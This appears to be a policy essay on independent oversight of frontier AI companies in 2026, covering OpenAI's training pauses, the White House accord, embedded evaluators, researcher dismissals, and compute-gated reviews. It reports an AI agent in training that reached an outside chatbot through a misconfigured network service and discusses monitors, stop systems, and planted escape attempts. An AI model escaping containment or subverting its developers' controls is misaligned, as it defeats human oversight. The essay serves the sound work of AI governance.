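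OpenAI has stopped work several times. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest model and said its largest planned run was on hold. It stopped again from September 20 to October 1, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. It then added two independent layers of blocking. On the four-outcome scale, the September episode counts as "work redesigned" after a temporary stop, although an incident rather than a scheduled review prompted the change.

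Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also published policies that tie safeguards to a model's measured abilities. Anthropic pledged before OpenAI did to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test their powerful models. Government testers are not paid by the companies, but tests shortly before a release cannot cover the preceding months of internal use.

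### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

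The accord itself had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

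These deadlines are mostly for hiring people and holding meetings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes a voluntary agreement, though the companies also have legal duties in California and the European Union.

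Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates. His office includes IARPA, so he could ask his own staff which questions about theft and misuse proved useful. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board's value will depend largely on whether its members can read the auditors' reports and demand answers.

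### Outsiders inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for independent evaluators. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months, two public reports |
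| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought their access fell short of Altman's pledge. The assessors' descriptions of that access support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant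 it.

The pilots are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from an AI governance research group, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Asking about a leak before training

IARPA once asked its program managers whether they would regret an invention if it leaked. An AI company could ask the same question about a model, ideally before a large training run, when there is nothing to steal yet. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the company's monitoring and train it to ignore its safety rules.

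A company should ask whether it would regret training a model if a spy stole it, a competitor imitated it, or it escaped containment. A competitor can imitate a model by training another one on its answers, and OpenAI already looks for users who do this. The July incident raised the possibility that a model could escape on its own.

Suppose a company expects its next model to find software flaws faster than any human team. If the company keeps control of the model, it can give maintainers of important software several months to make repairs, but if the model leaks in its first week, attackers can start at the same time as defenders. The company might still train the model, but only after improving its security and arranging early access for defenders. OpenAI's Daybreak program already reserves some advanced cybersecurity abilities for vetted specialists.

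To answer the question, the company needs a written forecast of what the model will be able to do. The forecast will sometimes be wrong, so the company should ask the question again whenever a partly trained model exceeds it. OpenAI's framework has a useful rule for uncertain cases, under which OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a danger threshold because it could not rule that out.

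The easiest way to evade the question, as at IARPA, is to reply that a rival will build the same thing anyway. Executives who say so should at least have to estimate how many months' difference their decision would make. A company could also drop the question, as ARPA-H dropped its question about misuse, unless the board has to approve its removal.

### A safety reviewer with two bosses

An AI company could also adopt the double reporting lines that the National Research Council described in 2014. The safety reviewer for a training run would then answer to both the run's manager and a head of safety.

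This works only if the two bosses want different things. The National Academies pointed out that in a small organization the same person may hold both roles. A large AI company can have a similar problem if both bosses report to a chief executive who wants to release the model. The head of safety therefore needs direct access to a board committee. It would also help if the reviewer's pay did not depend on the release, but this is difficult at a company that pays staff partly in shares.

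Because either boss can remove the reviewer, a manager could remove one for doing the job well. A company could require the board committee to hear from the reviewer before any removal takes effect.

Adding a second boss also doesn't guarantee that the work gets checked twice. The National Research Council attributed most lapses in safety engineering to people not doing what their organization relied on them to do. Its example was a typing error in a launch vehicle's data that several layers of checkers could miss. A company could test its reviewers by occasionally planting a known flaw in the documents for a training run and seeing who finds it.

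### Outside reviewers under confidentiality

Outsiders with security clearances can review secret military work, and an AI company can get a similar result by having outside assessors sign a confidentiality agreement. The assessors need enough access to find problems, the right to say publicly what they were not allowed to see, and someone to report to who can act on their findings.

OpenAI's pilots meet part of this standard. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and refused. If it disagrees with OpenAI, it can go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted report. DARPA's Living Foundries advisers had no such formal way to bypass the program manager. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

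The most serious restriction is that Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about it. The public will learn only about the released models, though the July incident involved an unreleased one. OpenAI may have good reasons to hide what an unreleased model can do, but it could let assessors publish whether its safeguards worked. A competitor would learn very little from a result such as "The monitors missed three of 40 planted attempts to escape."

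OpenAI also approves the individual assessors and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since governments do the same with security clearances, but a company could use it to keep out its most persistent critics. Screening would be harder to misuse if the assessors could publish how many people the company had rejected and, in general terms, why.

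Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Lack of influence is the hardest of these problems to fix by contract, because a company can still use a model internally after an assessor reports that doing so is unsafe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

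Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke company policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with it.

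The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator could still send it something the rules did not allow. Outsiders cannot judge whether that happened without seeing the messages and the exact policy. OpenAI announced METR's new assessment five weeks later, so it had not cut METR off.

But a reviewer needs candid answers from current employees, who will have noticed the dismissals. In a letter, the three dismissed employees said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They are parties to the dispute, and there is no public measure of how other employees reacted. Even so, an engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs.

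The terms of the new assessments also bar Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule stops one employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over how much its employees' evidence counts.

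A company could reduce the risk to its staff by giving them a short written list of what they may tell a named assessor. If the company accused an employee of disclosing too much, the board committee could hear both sides before any dismissal, and the assessor could give evidence. The 1997 rules for secret experiments on people set a precedent by letting a single dissenting member of a review board appeal to an official outside the agency. The public record of the OpenAI dismissals describes no comparable appeal.

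### What drug approval shows

US drug approval combines confidentiality with independent review, and the industry pays for it. It works roughly like this:

1. A company learns early what evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will need, and designs its trials accordingly.
2. It submits its confidential data and pays a fee, which covers the cost of the review.
3. The FDA's own reviewers examine the data.
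4. The FDA approves or refuses the drug.
5. It may attach conditions, such as a further trial after the drug goes on sale.

The review costs about 0.1% of the investment in an approved drug. According to the National Academies, producing the data adds little cost, because companies would do most of that work anyway.

The same share of a $1 billion AI project would be $1 million, enough to pay for a serious assessment. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of two person-years. At $400,000 per person per year, including overheads, that would cost $800,000. The figures for drugs are more than a decade old and the $400,000 is a guess, but the cost of reviewers still seems a poor reason to avoid review.

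Companies pay the FDA, a public agency that they did not choose and cannot dismiss, which is much safer than paying a private auditor. The FDA's standards are also predictable enough that a company can often tell from early results whether to continue. The Academies saw reason to believe that the agency's advice improves the research.

AI review does not yet have standards like the FDA's for drugs. An FDA reviewer asks whether a drug treats a particular disease safely, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its makers never listed. An AI company can also profit from an unreleased model by using it to write software, whereas a drug company gains nothing by giving its staff an unapproved medicine. An AI version of the FDA would therefore need to review a model before internal use as well as before sale. Uniform rules can keep out smaller firms that lack the necessary expertise,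 so the requirements should probably apply only to the most capable models.

### Holding back computing power

The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review can hold up a grant. The nearest equivalent inside an AI company is withholding computing power. If a training run cannot continue until the review is finished, reviewers do not have to rely on persuasion.

A company could release computing power in portions, which would also help reviewers catch abilities that appear only during training. In a 100-day run, for instance, the first portion might last ten days. Reviewers would then test a saved copy of the model, compare the results with the forecast, and release enough computing power for the next 30 days if they found nothing alarming. Pausing training for three reviews of three days each would add nine days to the run. Continuing to train during the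 reviews would avoid almost all of that delay, but the model might develop a dangerous ability before the reviewers finished. The company could pause training only in runs expected to produce large advances.

OpenAI already has a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. The published account does not include how much of that time people spent deciding. The ability to stop a model quickly is of limited use if nobody on duty has clear authority to give the order.

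Company executives who can withhold computing power can also release it early when a competitor announces a better model. They could also split it among several smaller runs that each fall below the threshold for review, which would be a case of "work moved elsewhere". To prevent such splitting, the limit should apply to a project's total computing power.

For the review to be binding, someone outside management would have to control the release. A board committee is the simplest choice, although its members also have duties to the organization. A cloud computing supplier could do it under contract, but it may own part of the AI company or compete with it. A regulator would be more independent but would need a law giving it that power.

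### A record that an auditor can check later

A written record is the easiest of the five features to adopt, and OpenAI already has part of one. Its framework requires a documented justification for accepting a model's serious risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Such a record is better than a simple approval because an auditor can later check whether those conditions arose and whether anybody noticed.

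The record should also include the objections that managers rejected and the names of the people who made the decision. Nobody should be able to edit it without leaving a trace. An auditor reviewing the July incident, for example, would want to know what the staff thought the models could do, who approved the test, and whether anyone had doubted the barriers beforehand. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own reports on that incident, so there is a precedent for letting outsiders investigate.

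The most likely failure is a polished but incomplete record. Employees who expect a lawsuit may discuss their doubts by telephone and write down only the conclusion. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the record with a source those employees did not write, such as the computing logs, which would show every large training run, including any that had no safety documents.

Under OpenAI's incident policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. As another check, an auditor could compare the proposals with the incidents OpenAI published and ask why any were left out. The accord's auditors could start doing this in January if their contracts give them access to the proposals.

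### Speed, trade secrets and capture

Such reviews can make a careful company lose to a careless one, which is the usual complaint about them. This also harms the public if the careless company's model is the one everybody uses. But incidents delay companies too. OpenAI's pauses in August and September together lasted almost four weeks. A review that prevented one such pause would make up for some of the time the review took, though nobody can show that a review would have prevented either.

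Delay can also harm the people a technology would help. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists argued that the FDA was taking too long to approve promising drugs. The agency adopted a standard for certain drugs that weighed their risks against their benefits, but it still reviewed them. An AI company could likewise have a faster procedure for a model that repairs urgent security flaws, releasing it to fewer users with closer monitoring until the full review is complete.

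Companies also worry that an outsider will learn a valuable training method and take it to a competitor. They can limit this risk by having assessors work on supervised devices, checking for conflicts of interest, and requiring a waiting period before an assessor joins a rival. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Since the company has already let four organizations in, trade secrets better justify redacting a report than refusing a review.

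Capture is harder to prevent, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Such work can still be good, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, but a nonprofit can do only a limited amount of unpaid work for some of the world's richest companies.

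The accord's six signatories could instead pay fixed fees into a common fund, as drug companies pay the FDA, and let an independent office assign the auditors. No company could then replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The office should not be part of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which want to buy the same models.
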